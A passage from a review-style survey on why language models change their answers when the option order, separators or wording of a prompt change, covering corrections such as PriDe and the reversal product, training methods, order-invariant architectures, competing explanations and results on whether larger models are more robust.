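Take the question about the planet with the shortest day. Suppose the model's support for Saturn, Earth, Jupiter and Mars is in the ratio 3 : 1 : 4 : 1, and its preferences for A, B, C and D are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1.5 : 1. The four rotations then give these probabilities:

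| Options at A, B, C, D | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn, Earth, Jupiter, Mars | 50% | 11% | 33% | 6% |
| Mars, Saturn, Earth, Jupiter | 21% | 41% | 10% | 28% |
| Jupiter, Mars, Saturn, Earth | 62% | 10% | 23% | 5% |
| Earth, Jupiter, Mars, Saturn | 19% | 52% | 10% | 19% |
| Estimated preference | 40% | 27% | 20% | 13% |

In the original order, the model answers A, Saturn. Dividing 50% by 40% gives 1.25 for Saturn, and dividing 33.3% by 20% gives 1.67 for Jupiter, so the corrected answer is Jupiter. The correction is exact here because the invented model fits PriDe's assumption and the estimate comes from the same question. In a real test, the estimate is an average over other questions.

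Zheng and colleagues found that PriDe mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence, usually to the model's original second choice. A letter preference estimated in one subject area worked reasonably well in others, with a slight loss of accuracy when the areas were very different. Each model therefore seems to have a similar letter preference across many questions.

### Multiplying the probabilities from two orders

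Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, proposed asking every question twice, the second time with the options in reverse, and multiplying each option's two probabilities. Ok and colleagues call this the reversal product. For the same invented model, it gives:

| Option | Original order | Reversed order | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn | 50% (at A) | 19% (at D) | 0.097 |
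| Earth | 11% (at B) | 10% (at C) | 0.011 |
| Jupiter | 33% (at C) | 52% (at B) | 0.172 |
| Mars | 6% (at D) | 19% (at A) | 0.011 |

Jupiter wins again. The preferences for A and D, which help Saturn, multiply to 3 (3 × 1), and those for C and B, which help Jupiter, also multiply to 3 (1.5 × 2), so the preferences cancel.

Reversing the answer order doesn't always cancel the model's letter preferences. Suppose the model's preference for A is twice as strong as for any other letter, and it treats B, C and D alike. Saturn's product is then proportional to 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 and Jupiter's to 4 × 4 = 16, so the answer is still Saturn. PriDe would have corrected this error. Reversal cancels a preference that changes steadily from A to D, but not a combined preference for A and D over B and C.

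Ok and colleagues confirmed this by adding artificial preferences to the scores that real models had given on MMLU. A preference that shifted gradually from the first option to the last changed none of the reversal product's answers, but the reversal product removed almost none of a preference for the outer letters, A and D. PriDe largely removed every pattern they tried. The models' own preferences mix such patterns, and on four-option tests the reversal leaves about half of a typical preference, measured by its standard deviation.

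Wei and colleagues report that the method raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on six tests by 2.3 to 4.6 points over the average of the two orders. The method takes twice as many runs as an ordinary test.

### The corrections compared

Ok and colleagues applied both corrections to the same stored probabilities, on those of their tests with at least three options. Their measures included the range of accuracy as the correct answer moves from letter to letter, and the share of model pairs whose ranking changes when the options rotate.

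| Correction | Accuracy range across letters (points) | Flip rate | Rankings that reverse | Accuracy (points) | Consistently wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | – | 15.4% | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 | unchanged | 15.4% | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Reversal product | 8.2 | −42% | 10.6% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal product | 5.3 | −42% | 10.6% | +2.9 | +6.6 |

The 42% figure is the average proportional change across model-test pairs. Ok and colleagues also describe the effect as removing about a third of the questions whose answers flip.

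PriDe and the reversal product had nearly the same effect on the accuracy range, but PriDe hardly reduced the number of answers that depend on order. With PriDe, 3.5% of questions stopped flipping and 2.7% started. It did change which letters the model chose on flipping questions. The letter the model was biased toward received 34.9% of those answers before any correction and 22.8% with PriDe.

A control experiment supports the view that PriDe removes a real preference. Dividing the model's answer probabilities by its letter preferences raised accuracy by 0.5 points. When Ok and colleagues assigned the same preferences to the wrong letters, accuracy fell by 0.6 points and the answers became more lopsided. A tester can therefore remove much of a model's letter preference with simple arithmetic on the output, without changing the model.

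PriDe largely removed the artificial preferences, which applied equally to all questions, so most of the remaining flips probably have another cause. Letter preferences may differ between questions, or the model's assessment of an option may change with the options next to it. Adjusting for one fixed set of preferences can't correct either problem.

With the reversal product, the model's answer stopped changing with option order on 15.9% of questions and started changing on only 0.9%. Of the answers that stopped changing, about 39% settled on a wrong option, which accounts for the 6.2-point rise in consistently wrong answers. The other 61% became right in every order, but many had already been right in some orders, so accuracy rose by much less.

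The rise in consistently wrong answers overstates the harm done by the correction. About two in five of the questions that became consistently wrong had already been wrong in every rotation, with the model switching between wrong options. In nine cases out of ten, the option it settled on was already its most frequent choice. The reversal product thus mostly finds the answer that a model favours across orders, and for many unstable questions that answer is wrong.

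### Correcting for the layout

The same kind of correction works on spacing and separators. Seleznyov and colleagues compared four methods on eight open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using 52 Super-NaturalInstructions tasks and ten layouts per task. Their baseline was an ordinary prompt with two worked examples. They counted a method as successful on a model if it significantly reduced the average spread across layouts.

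Batch calibration did best, reducing the spread on six of the eight models and raising average accuracy on all eight. It is a relative of contextual calibration that uses real questions instead of "N/A". For each label, it computes

corrected score = log probability for this question − average log probability over a batch of questions

If a dash makes the model favour "positive" on every review, the average score for "positive" rises, and subtracting that average removes the advantage. The success of this correction is evidence that a layout often changes answers by making the model favour one label whatever the input, much as the order of worked examples did in GPT-3.

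Batch calibration can't distinguish a label that the layout favours from one that is often correct. When Seleznyov and colleagues changed the tasks so that 90% of the questions had the same answer, its performance fell more than that of any other method. It also needs a fixed set of labels, so it can't correct free text. The same models were less stable across layouts when they wrote their answers than when they ranked the options. For Gemma 2 9B, the average standard deviation across layouts was 16 points for written answers and 1.5 for ranked ones. The written answers had to match the expected string exactly, so grading errors probably account for some of that difference.

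Template ensembles, which average the label probabilities over several layouts, reduced the spread on four models but lowered accuracy, because one bad layout could pull down the average. Majority voting is less vulnerable to this and doesn't need access to probabilities. On ten tasks, it cut the average spread from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, without changing accuracy. Sensitivity-aware decoding, which penalizes answers that change when random tokens in the prompt change, ranked last in answer quality.

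### Training on varied prompts

A model might be sensitive to layout because its training never showed that layout is irrelevant. Seleznyov and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning each model on instructions shown in several layouts with the same answer. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Accuracy rose considerably, but the spread across layouts fell significantly on only one of eight models and rose on another. Adding a penalty for giving different answers to two layouts of the same question produced a larger spread and lower accuracy than training on varied layouts alone.

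These failures show that a little extra variety in training isn't enough to make a model ignore layout. More extensive training might still work, since LoRA changes little of the network and the training sets were small compared with the text a model has already seen.

#### When phrasings pull in different directions

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis by Frederic Sadrieh, examines why training on varied prompts may fail. It concerns the wording of instructions, not separators. Sadrieh trained four models on 48 datasets, each with several phrasings of the same task, and tested them on 11 other datasets. On average, 54% of the variation across phrasings depended on which phrasing was paired with which question, so no phrasing was best for all questions.

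During training, each phrasing produces a gradient, a list of how much to raise or lower every parameter. In Llama 3.2 1B, the gradients from at least two phrasings had opposite signs for 57% of the parameters. That is less than the roughly 94% expected if the signs were random across five phrasings. Averaging the gradients still shrank the update by about a fifth.

Sadrieh's method Prompt-TIES replaces the ordinary average of the gradients from different phrasings. It first discards the smallest 20% of values in each phrasing's gradient. Then, for each parameter, it picks the direction with the larger total and averages only the values in that direction. If four phrasings give changes of +0.6, +0.4, −0.2 and −0.4 for a parameter, the ordinary average is +0.1, while Prompt-TIES averages the two positive values to get +0.5.

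On the two small models, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, this method and a variant roughly halved how much the score on a single question varied across phrasings. Ordinary training on mixed phrasings gave the highest accuracy on three of the four models but didn't reliably reduce that variation. So for the small models, the way training combined the phrasings mattered as well as their variety. The two methods' advantage in reducing variation disappeared on the two models with 8 billion parameters. Sadrieh suspects this is because of LoRA, which only those two used, but the comparison can't separate its effect from that of size.

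Here too, stable answers could be wrong. Sadrieh looked at six questions on which the ordinarily trained model was especially unstable. After Prompt-TIES, the model's answers to four of them no longer changed with the phrasing, but one of those four answers was wrong.

#### Training on several kinds of question

The clearest success for varied training concerns a much larger change than a separator. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, with three wordings of each. They counted a model as solving a question in one of these forms if it got at least two of the three wordings right. These are the results for GLM4-9B, an open model:

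| Training | Multiple-choice accuracy | Solved in at least one form | Solved in all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 76.7% | 12.1% |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2% | 81.6% | 12.1% |
| 30% of questions in all four forms | 51.6% | 90.4% | 17.0% |
| All questions in all four forms | 52.7% | 92.2% | 19.6% |

The training runs in the second and third rows used the same number of instances, so the gain in the last column came from variety rather than more training. Extra multiple-choice training made the model better at multiple choice but no more consistent. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, solving 6.8% in all four forms after multiple-choice training and 13.0% after mixed training.

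Liu and colleagues measure robustness as the share of questions solved in at least one form that were solved in all four, which rose from 16% to 21% with full training. True/false questions complicate this measure, since a model can solve that form with a lucky guess. An alternative is the share of questions solved as fill-in-the-blank that were solved in all four forms. By this measure, the untrained model scored 49%, the model with only multiple-choice training 53%, and both models with mixed training about 60%. Mixed training still helps, but the gain relative to the untrained model is smaller than under the first measure.

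A missing training signal therefore explains part of the model's inconsistency between open and multiple-choice questions. This result doesn't apply directly to separators. The mixed training gave the model practice in a skill needed to answer open questions but not to pick a letter, whereas reading a dash in place of a colon takes no extra skill.

#### Rewarding agreement between orders

Training can also target flips directly. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. For each question, the algorithm puts the options in several orders and samples several answers for each order. It converts each letter back to the option it stands for, so that "A" in one order and "C" in another can count as the same answer. Each output receives a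 separate reward, and an answer also earns a consistency reward if it matches the majority choice across the orders. When the model judges responses against each other, the algorithm compares its verdicts in pairs instead.

A model that always answers A would receive little consistency reward, because A stands for a different option in each order. The reward therefore discourages both flips and letter preferences, while PriDe corrects only the preferences. But the majority answer can be wrong, and rewarding agreement alone would also reward a model for consistently choosing the same wrong option, as happened with many questions under the reversal product. Evaluations of such a method therefore need to measure accuracy as well as the flip rate.

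### Designs that cannot see the order

It is possible to build a model whose answer cannot depend on the order of the options. An ordinary network gets information about order from the causal mask and from the position numbers attached to the tokens. *Set-LLM* (2025) changes both in four steps:

1. Remove the position numbers.
2. Replace the causal mask on the prompt with one that lets all its tokens draw on each other. The order of the options now makes no difference, but neither does the order of the words, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" look the same.
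3. Add new position numbers that run through the words of each option but start from the same number for every option.
4. Block attention between options, so that the words of one don't mix with the words of another.

In the planet question, the vectors for "Saturn" and "Jupiter" then depend on the question and on their own words, but not on each other. The token that produces the answer takes a weighted sum over all of them, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so swapping the two planets doesn't change the answer.

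An earlier method, Set-Based Prompting, makes similar changes to an existing model without retraining it. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (2024) tested it on MMLU with Llama 2 models. Every model's accuracy with the method fell within or above the middle half of its accuracies across all 24 ordinary orders. Removing order dependence completely therefore did little harm to accuracy, but it didn't reveal much hidden ability either. Changing only the mask reduced the variation much more than changing only the position numbers, although the size of the effect differed between models. This agrees with the evidence from moved passages that the mask is a major source of order effects.

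The guarantee of order independence holds only if the options are unnumbered, so the model can't simply reply with a letter from an ordered list. According to *Order Independence With Finetuning* (2025), a model may also perform worse on options presented without an order if it never saw such input in training. Because the model processes each option without access to the others, it can compare them only after the list ends, and an option such as "both of the above" loses its meaning.

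## What the effects imply about how the model decides

Correcting for a model's average letter preference leaves most of its answer changes in place, so a fixed preference can't fully explain them. There are four main explanations. Formatting and answer order may change the answer only when the model is nearly undecided. They may be evidence about what kind of document the model is continuing. They may interfere with expressing an answer the model has. Or the model may have no settled answer.

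### Content decides, and form settles close calls

On the close-call account, a model's answer depends on the content of the options, and a preference for a letter, position or label changes the answer only when two options have nearly equal support. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjectured this about answer order, and Zheng and colleagues' simple model, which adds support and preference together, expresses the same idea. If this account is right, formatting and answer order can change many answers and still play a small part in how the model reaches them.

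The account predicts that flips are concentrated on questions with small margins, and Ok and colleagues found this pattern. It is also consistent with the finding that formats that work well for one model rarely work well for another, since two models may have small margins on different questions or have different biases.

This account's weakness is that a large enough push can overturn any answer, so one could call every flip a close call after the fact. Removing two colons changed the answer for most passages in Sclar and colleagues' stereotype task, and it seems odd to say that content decided the answer there. The account also doesn't explain why a model is biased towards A, or why a colon should make one label more likely than another.

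### Layout as evidence about the document

Layout is a good clue to whether a document is an exam paper, a forum post or a computer program, so a model that ignored it would predict the next token less well. On the text-predictor account, a model that changes its answer with the layout may therefore be doing what it was originally trained to do.

Here is an invented example, using the question about the planet with the shortest day. Suppose the training text contains two kinds of document with such questions, in equal numbers. Published answer keys continue with C (Jupiter) 90% of the time and A (Saturn) 10%. Posts in which people guess continue with C 30% of the time and A 70%. "Answer" is followed by a colon in 40% of the keys and 10% of the posts, and by a dash in 5% of the keys and 20% of the posts. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the document is an answer key:

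P(key | colon) = (0.5 × 0.40) / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.80

P(key | dash) = (0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.20

To predict the next letter, the model averages over the two kinds of document, weighted by these probabilities:

P(C | colon) = 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.78

P(C | dash) = 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.42

The model answers Jupiter with a colon and Saturn, at a probability of 58%, with a dash. Both are the best possible predictions from this training text. The model has the same information about Jupiter in both cases, but with a dash it predicts that the writer will get the answer wrong.

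*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) developed this idea mathematically to explain why worked examples help. In this theory, each training document has a hidden "concept" that determines which tokens tend to follow which. A model given worked examples infers the concept they share and predicts accordingly. But such prompts are unlike natural text, which complicates the inference. A biography might go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, whereas a prompt jumps from one person's nationality to the next person's name.

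Xie and colleagues proved that predictions still approach the best possible as the number of examples grows, provided each example carries more information about the concept than the unnatural joins take away. The more common the delimiter is under wrong concepts compared with the right one, the more information each example must carry. They also mention that a badly chosen delimiter could look like part of the question, which fits the question mark that Su and colleagues tried.

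The theory was tested on small networks trained on artificial text generated from five concepts. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10% to 40%, so order effects can arise in text unrelated to human language. However, the network in that test approximated the ideal predictor poorly. Even with 64 examples it reached only 60% accuracy, while a network of another type and similar size reached 96%. The order effect may therefore have come from mistakes in the network's inference.

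McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, applied Bayes' rule to the answer itself:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

When the model isn't certain which output belongs to the input, it favors outputs that are common as text. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely string of words, although the decoding rule was the same. McCoy and colleagues claim only that training should make the network behave roughly as if it calculated how well an output fits the input and how common that output is, not that it actually does so.

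In a direct test of form, GPT-4 also had to multiply three-digit numbers written in different ways. It was right 46% of the time when the numbers were in digits, 39% when they were in lower-case words and 17% when the words had alternating capitals ("tWo HuNdReD"). The gap between digits and lower-case words could be chance, but the drop with alternating capitals is too large for that. Hardly anyone writes multiplication problems in alternating capitals, so the drop fits the explanation that the model does worse on forms that are rare in its training text.

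Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) provide further support in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*. They compared roughly a hundred or more wordings of the instructions for each of several tasks, expecting models to do better with familiar wordings. They measured familiarity by perplexity because few of the exact wordings appear in the training data (9 of 108 for one task). On that task, sorting news by topic, perplexity and accuracy had a strong correlation in the expected direction for the largest OPT model (−0.77). On film reviews, however, less familiar wordings tended to give the right label a higher probability (correlation 0.35). Familiarity is therefore a useful predictor on some tasks but misleading on others. They varied the wording, so their results are only indirect evidence about separators and spacing.

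#### Three difficulties for this account

Formats that worked well for one model barely transferred to another, even between two sizes of LLaMA-2, which learned from the same text. This is evidence against the idea that layout matters because of the documents it accompanies, since models trained on the same text should then prefer the same layouts. Each model may estimate the probabilities of rare layouts badly in its own way, but then the effect comes from those errors and not from what the layout indicates.

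Another problem is that correct worked examples should soon outweigh the layout, but Su and colleagues found their large delimiter effects in prompts that already contained correct examples. In the invented case, a correct worked example is three times as likely in an answer key (90%) as in a guessing post (30%), if we assume the same rates for other questions. With a dash, the odds that the document is a key start at 1 to 4. One correct example raises them to 3 to 4, so the probability of C rises to 56% and Jupiter is the answer again. A second example raises the probability of C to 72%.

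The effect of example order is even harder to explain. If the examples are independent given the kind of document, an ideal Bayesian learner would give the same answer in every order, because Bayes' rule multiplies their probabilities and a product doesn't depend on the order of its factors. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes related evidence that language models violate the martingale property, which requires that a forecast stay the same on average as the learner sees more data of the kind it expects. The researchers who found this concluded that learning from examples in a prompt is not Bayesian.

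This doesn't refute the account, because the order of items in ordinary documents does carry information, and there is no reason for a text predictor to treat a list as shuffled. Bayesian explanations have remained popular, and the 2023 survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* lists several later studies that extend the work of Xie and colleagues. But if any order might be informative, the account doesn't predict which order should work best.

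### Having the answer but failing to express it

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues for applying an old distinction from linguistics to machines. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when asked to show that knowledge. Firestone uses the example of babies, who drop their toys as if they had no idea that objects fall. Yet when psychologists showed them puppet shows, they stared longer at an object that floated without support, as if surprised. They apparently knew about falling, but poor control of their hands kept the knowledge from showing.

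On the expression account, prompt sensitivity arises mostly because the layout, the demand for a single letter or the grading software hides the answer the model has. Hua and colleagues argue that this is likely for chat models because their instruction training includes many different layouts, so it would be surprising if another one badly confused them.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, object that researchers routinely make this allowance for people but seldom for models. They cite an example from Lampinen's work. An earlier study had found that people matched verbs to subjects in deeply nested sentences better than language models did, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models saw only the sentences. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

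It is hard to know which testing method better measures what a model can do. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) compared ways of testing the same ability. On number puzzles and trick questions, models generally did better when the researchers ranked a set of given answers by probability than when the models had to write the answer. Hua and colleagues found that written answers scored higher than ranked ones. The two results are compatible because each method adds a different difficulty. Writing requires the model to produce the exact digits, while first-token scoring requires it to match an option to a letter and begin with that letter. But researchers who always trust the higher score will interpret every gap between methods as hidden ability.

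Firestone's other example shows how to avoid this. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, possibly because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers got around that obstacle by teaching a chimpanzee called Nim to sign. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it more likely that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

Judging written answers also helps test whether layout changes a model's answer or only how the model expresses it, because the model no longer has to reply in a fixed form. Written answers are steadier than first-token scores, as expected if layout interferes with expression. But the answers to some questions still switched between right and wrong when people graded them. Unless something else interfered with how the model expressed those answers, the layout changed the answers themselves.

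### No stable answer

The last possibility is that a model only matches patterns in the text and has no answer that stays the same when the form of the question changes. McCoy and colleagues come close to this view. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32. Both did better when the prompt began with "In this task, you must return an answer based on an input", a sentence that adds no information. McCoy and colleagues conclude that these are primarily models of word sequences and not systems that manipulate ideas. They don't say that the models can't do the tasks, only that some forms are harder for them than others. Haller and colleagues found that the internal difference between true and false statements fades in odd-looking text, which also favours this account.

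Flips are concentrated on questions where the top options are nearly tied, which suggests that models have some stable answers. If they had none, easy questions should be about as unstable as hard ones. In the rotation experiments, models also chose the same option on most questions as it moved through all the letters. This rules out matching by letter or position alone, but not all surface matching. A model could still match words that often occur together, such as "radiator" and "heat", because reordering the options doesn't change that association.

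It is easier to defend the more modest claim that models may have stable answers to many questions and none to the rest. But this account is hard to distinguish from the close-call account, because a model that gives two options equal support has no stable answer.

### Results that fit two accounts

None of the four findings used as tests here fits only one account. Flips are concentrated on close calls, which fits the text-predictor account about as well as the close-call account. In the invented example, suppose answer keys gave C 99% of the time and guessing posts gave it 80%. The dash would then leave C at 84%, and the answer wouldn't change. Layout changes the answer only when different kinds of document usually give different answers, and the model's margin is likely to be small on many such questions.

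The close-call and surface-matching accounts are both consistent with good formats failing to transfer, and with answers to some questions switching between right and wrong under every kind of grading. The text-predictor and expression accounts are both consistent with written answers staying steady. A layout can affect whether a document continues with a bare letter or a full sentence, and first-token scoring can wrongly count that difference as a change of answer.

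Testers could distinguish between some of these accounts by taking questions that a model answers confidently in an ordinary layout and asking them again in a layout that mostly accompanies wrong answers in the training text. Many of the confident answers should change if the text-predictor account is right, while most should stay the same if the close-call account is right. The test requires a model with public training data, so that testers can count how often wrong answers follow each layout.

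For now, the best explanation probably depends on the edit. Near-ties between options explain much of the effect of reordering them, and difficulty expressing answers explains much of the effect of rewording instructions for chat models. No explanation for the large effects of separators on base models is as well supported.

### Does a changed answer show a lack of understanding?

A model may answer Jupiter after a colon and Saturn after a dash. This shows that it doesn't understand the question only if understanding a question requires giving the same answer to every equivalent version of it.

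People don't meet that standard. They chose "is honest" less often when a list of qualities was shown in reverse order, and nobody concludes that they didn't understand the word. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses the bias behind such double standards, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner named "anthropofabulation". Someone with this bias judges other minds or machines against an inflated picture of human ability, and so treats a model's slip as ignorance but a person's as a mere lapse.

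The premise is more plausible if it allows for occasional lapses, and critics of the models can then make three reasonable points. First, in exams at least, order effects look much smaller in people than in many models. Second, human lapses have familiar causes, such as limited memory or attention, and replacing a colon with a dash doesn't obviously strain either. Third, if every failure can be blamed on performance rather than a lack of ability, no result could show that a model lacks an ability. McCoy and colleagues suspect that people would be less sensitive than GPT-4 to capital letters in a multiplication problem, but they note that nobody had tested people on the same problems.

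Millière and Rathkopf limit the excuse by counting an obstacle as external to an ability only if the failure comes from parts of the system that don't contribute to its successes. By this test, GPT-2's tendency to answer A looks excusable, because researchers could largely remove it by changing one vector, as if a separate part were interfering. But the causal mask operates in every answer the model gives, right or wrong, so order effects that come from the mask are part of the model's normal way of answering and aren't excusable.

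They also link competence to generality. Memorizing a table of sums isn't competence at addition, because the table doesn't cover other sums. Similarly, a method that works after a colon but not after a dash is less general than one that works after both. Format sensitivity can therefore show that an ability is narrower than a single test score suggests, without showing that the ability is absent.

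A constant answer doesn't prove understanding either. Set-LLM's attention mechanism makes it give the same answer in every order, even if that answer is nonsense. Models can also be too stable. Webson and Pavlick's models did well even with misleading instructions, though a reader following those instructions would have done something else. A good test of understanding therefore needs both edits that change the meaning and edits that don't, and the answer should change only when the meaning does.

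### Does it show a lack of belief?

Consistency is more plausibly part of what belief means. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a behavioural definition, close to the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's, under which a model believes something if it consistently says so when asked directly. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, likewise treats a model's answers as beliefs only if they stay consistent across related questions.

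Under such a definition, a flip counts against the model having a belief, but only on the question where the flip occurs. Phi-3-mini gave four different answers about the radiator when the options rotated, so it had no belief about what a radiator gives off. It still had beliefs on the questions where it kept to one option, though a belief was false if that option was wrong.

Some researchers think that requiring strict consistency for belief is too demanding. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) points out that many of the stricter definitions of belief would also exclude beliefs that people really hold. An alternative is to treat belief as a matter of degree. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin (2026) asks whether an observer can estimate a single number from a model's outputs, interpret it as a degree of belief, and use it to predict the model's responses to new prompts.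 Smolin finds that this works well enough for highly capable models that it is useful to describe them as having beliefs.

On this view, a flip between two nearly equal options is not a serious problem, because the model's degree of belief may have hardly changed. The radiator question is harder to explain. To predict how far the probability of "electrical" fell when it moved from A to B, an observer would need to know both the model's degree of belief and how strongly Phi-3-mini favours A on that question.

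## Whether the effects shrink with scale and with reasoning

If layout and answer order mostly affect questions on which a model is nearly undecided, stronger models should change their answers less often, because they should have fewer such questions. Testing this means checking separately whether the spread in accuracy across equivalent prompts falls, whether the share of questions with changing answers falls, and whether either falls by more than higher accuracy alone would explain. The last check is needed because a model that makes fewer mistakes can show less variation even if layout and order influence it as much as before.

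The additive model, in which a letter preference changes an answer only when it exceeds the margin, shows how this can happen. Suppose two language models both favour A by 0.5. On ten questions, the weaker one has margins of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 1.0, so reordering the options can change four of its answers. The stronger one has margins three times as large, from 0.3 to 3.0, so reordering can change only one answer, even though its preference for A is the same.

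### Early comparisons of large and small models

Early results on scale are mixed. When Lu and colleagues reordered the worked examples, the largest GPT-3's accuracy stayed steady on film reviews, averaging 94%, but varied on the Subj dataset, averaging 71%.

Sclar and colleagues searched 320 formats and found a median spread of 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5. They scored the two models by different methods, and the models also differ in their training, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of size.

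Su and colleagues conclude that larger models are just as sensitive to the delimiter between worked examples, but their results vary by benchmark. Moving from Llama-3.1-8B to the 70B version reduced the gap between the best and worst of 30 delimiters from 18.3 to 16.1 points on MMLU and from 5.8 to 2.6 on ARC-Challenge, but raised it from 29.1 to 40 on CommonsenseQA. The comparison covers only two models from one family and uses only the best and worst delimiters, so it can't settle whether sensitivity shrinks with scale.

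The scoring method can even decide whether size appears to help. Seleznyov and colleagues scored their eight small open models both by ranking the valid answers and by checking what the models wrote. These are the averages over 52 tasks, with accuracy in per cent and the standard deviation across layouts in points:

| Model | Accuracy, ranked | Deviation, ranked | Accuracy, written | Deviation, written |
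|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 58 | 3 | 48 | 14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66 | 1.5 | 55 | 16 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 46 | 4.5 | 46 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57 | 4.5 | 56 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63 | 3 | 63 | 5.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 55 | 4 | 49 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 61 | 4 | 59 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67 | 2 | 63 | 7 |

With ranking, the largest model in each family varies a third to a half less than the smallest, but with written answers, the larger models do not vary any less.

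Much stronger models were steadier even when they wrote their answers. On a subset of ten tasks, the standard deviation was 1.0 points for GPT-4.1 and 1.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 5.2 for Llama 3.1 8B and 5.8 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Higher accuracy can't explain GPT-4.1's smaller deviation, because it scored 62.4% on these tasks and Qwen scored 60.5%. This is the clearest case of sensitivity falling by more than higher accuracy would explain.

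GPT-4.1's advantage may come partly from being better at writing the exact string the software requires. Ranking removes that requirement, and Qwen's standard deviation under ranking was only 2 points, though that figure covers all 52 tasks. The true difference between the two models is probably smaller than it appears from their written answers.

### Typos, extra spaces and stray quotation marks

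Romanou and colleagues ran a broader test on newer models. Their suite, Brittlebench, makes 15 kinds of edit to existing benchmarks, in four groups:

- Six edits alter words or the spaces around them. They add typos, delete function words such as "of", split words, merge words, put spaces around punctuation, or insert runs of extra spaces.
- Three edits pad the prompt with five spaces, line breaks or quotation marks at each end.
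- Three edits add material, such as a persona or an emotional appeal.
- Three edits paraphrase the question.

None of them reorders the answer options or replaces a colon with a dash, so the suite covers only part of the sensitivity that Sclar et al. and others found.

For each model, Romanou and colleagues took the most damaging edit in each of four groups and averaged the four drops in accuracy. The table gives this average and the drops from four single edits, in percentage points, on six multiple-choice tests without worked examples. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the average drop as a percentage of the model's wrong answers on the unedited tests.

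| Model | Unedited accuracy | Typos | Deleted words | Runs of spaces | Quotation marks | Average worst drop | Rise in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 4.3 | 4.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 12% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 8.3 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 5.1 | 20% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.1 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 19% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 5.9 | 1.2 | 16.5 | 6.6 | 31% |
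| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 6.8 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 4.6 | 19% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 4.2 | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 10.5 | 5.7 | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5% | 9.3 | 6.2 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 11.5 | 20% |

The weakest model had the largest average drop and Claude the smallest, but the drops in between don't follow model size. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen dropped more than the 4-billion one, and GPT-5 dropped more than three of the open models. The figures are imprecise because they rest on only six benchmarks. For the worst edit to words, the 95% interval runs from 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and from 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5.

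Typos and deleted words lowered GPT-5's score the most, and they are also the edits most likely to slow down a human reader. Runs of extra spaces lowered Claude's score more than typos or deleted words did. Adding spaces is closer to a pure layout change, although the settings add one to ten spaces after about one character in ten, which may break up words. Larger models were not much more robust to typos, which lowered the score of every model except Claude by between 7 and 9.5 points.

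Llama-3.1-8B was far more sensitive than the others to quotation marks at the ends of the prompt, but this may be partly a grading problem. When the prompt also contained worked examples, the quotation marks reduced its accuracy from 33.1% to 10.7%, well below the roughly 20% to 25% expected from random guessing. The grading software accepted only a letter inside a special answer tag, so the model was probably failing to reply in the required form on many questions. Some of the difference between small and large models in this test is therefore probably due to how well they follow instructions about the form of the reply.

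The models also look more alike in the last column. Llama-3.1-8B lost more than four times as many points as Claude, but less than twice as much relative to how often each model was already wrong. By that relative measure, it lost about the same as GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B. The measure is rough, but it suggests that much of the apparent gain in steadiness comes from making fewer mistakes.

A single edit also changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Padding with line breaks or quotation marks changed the ranking most, and adding spaces around punctuation changed it least.

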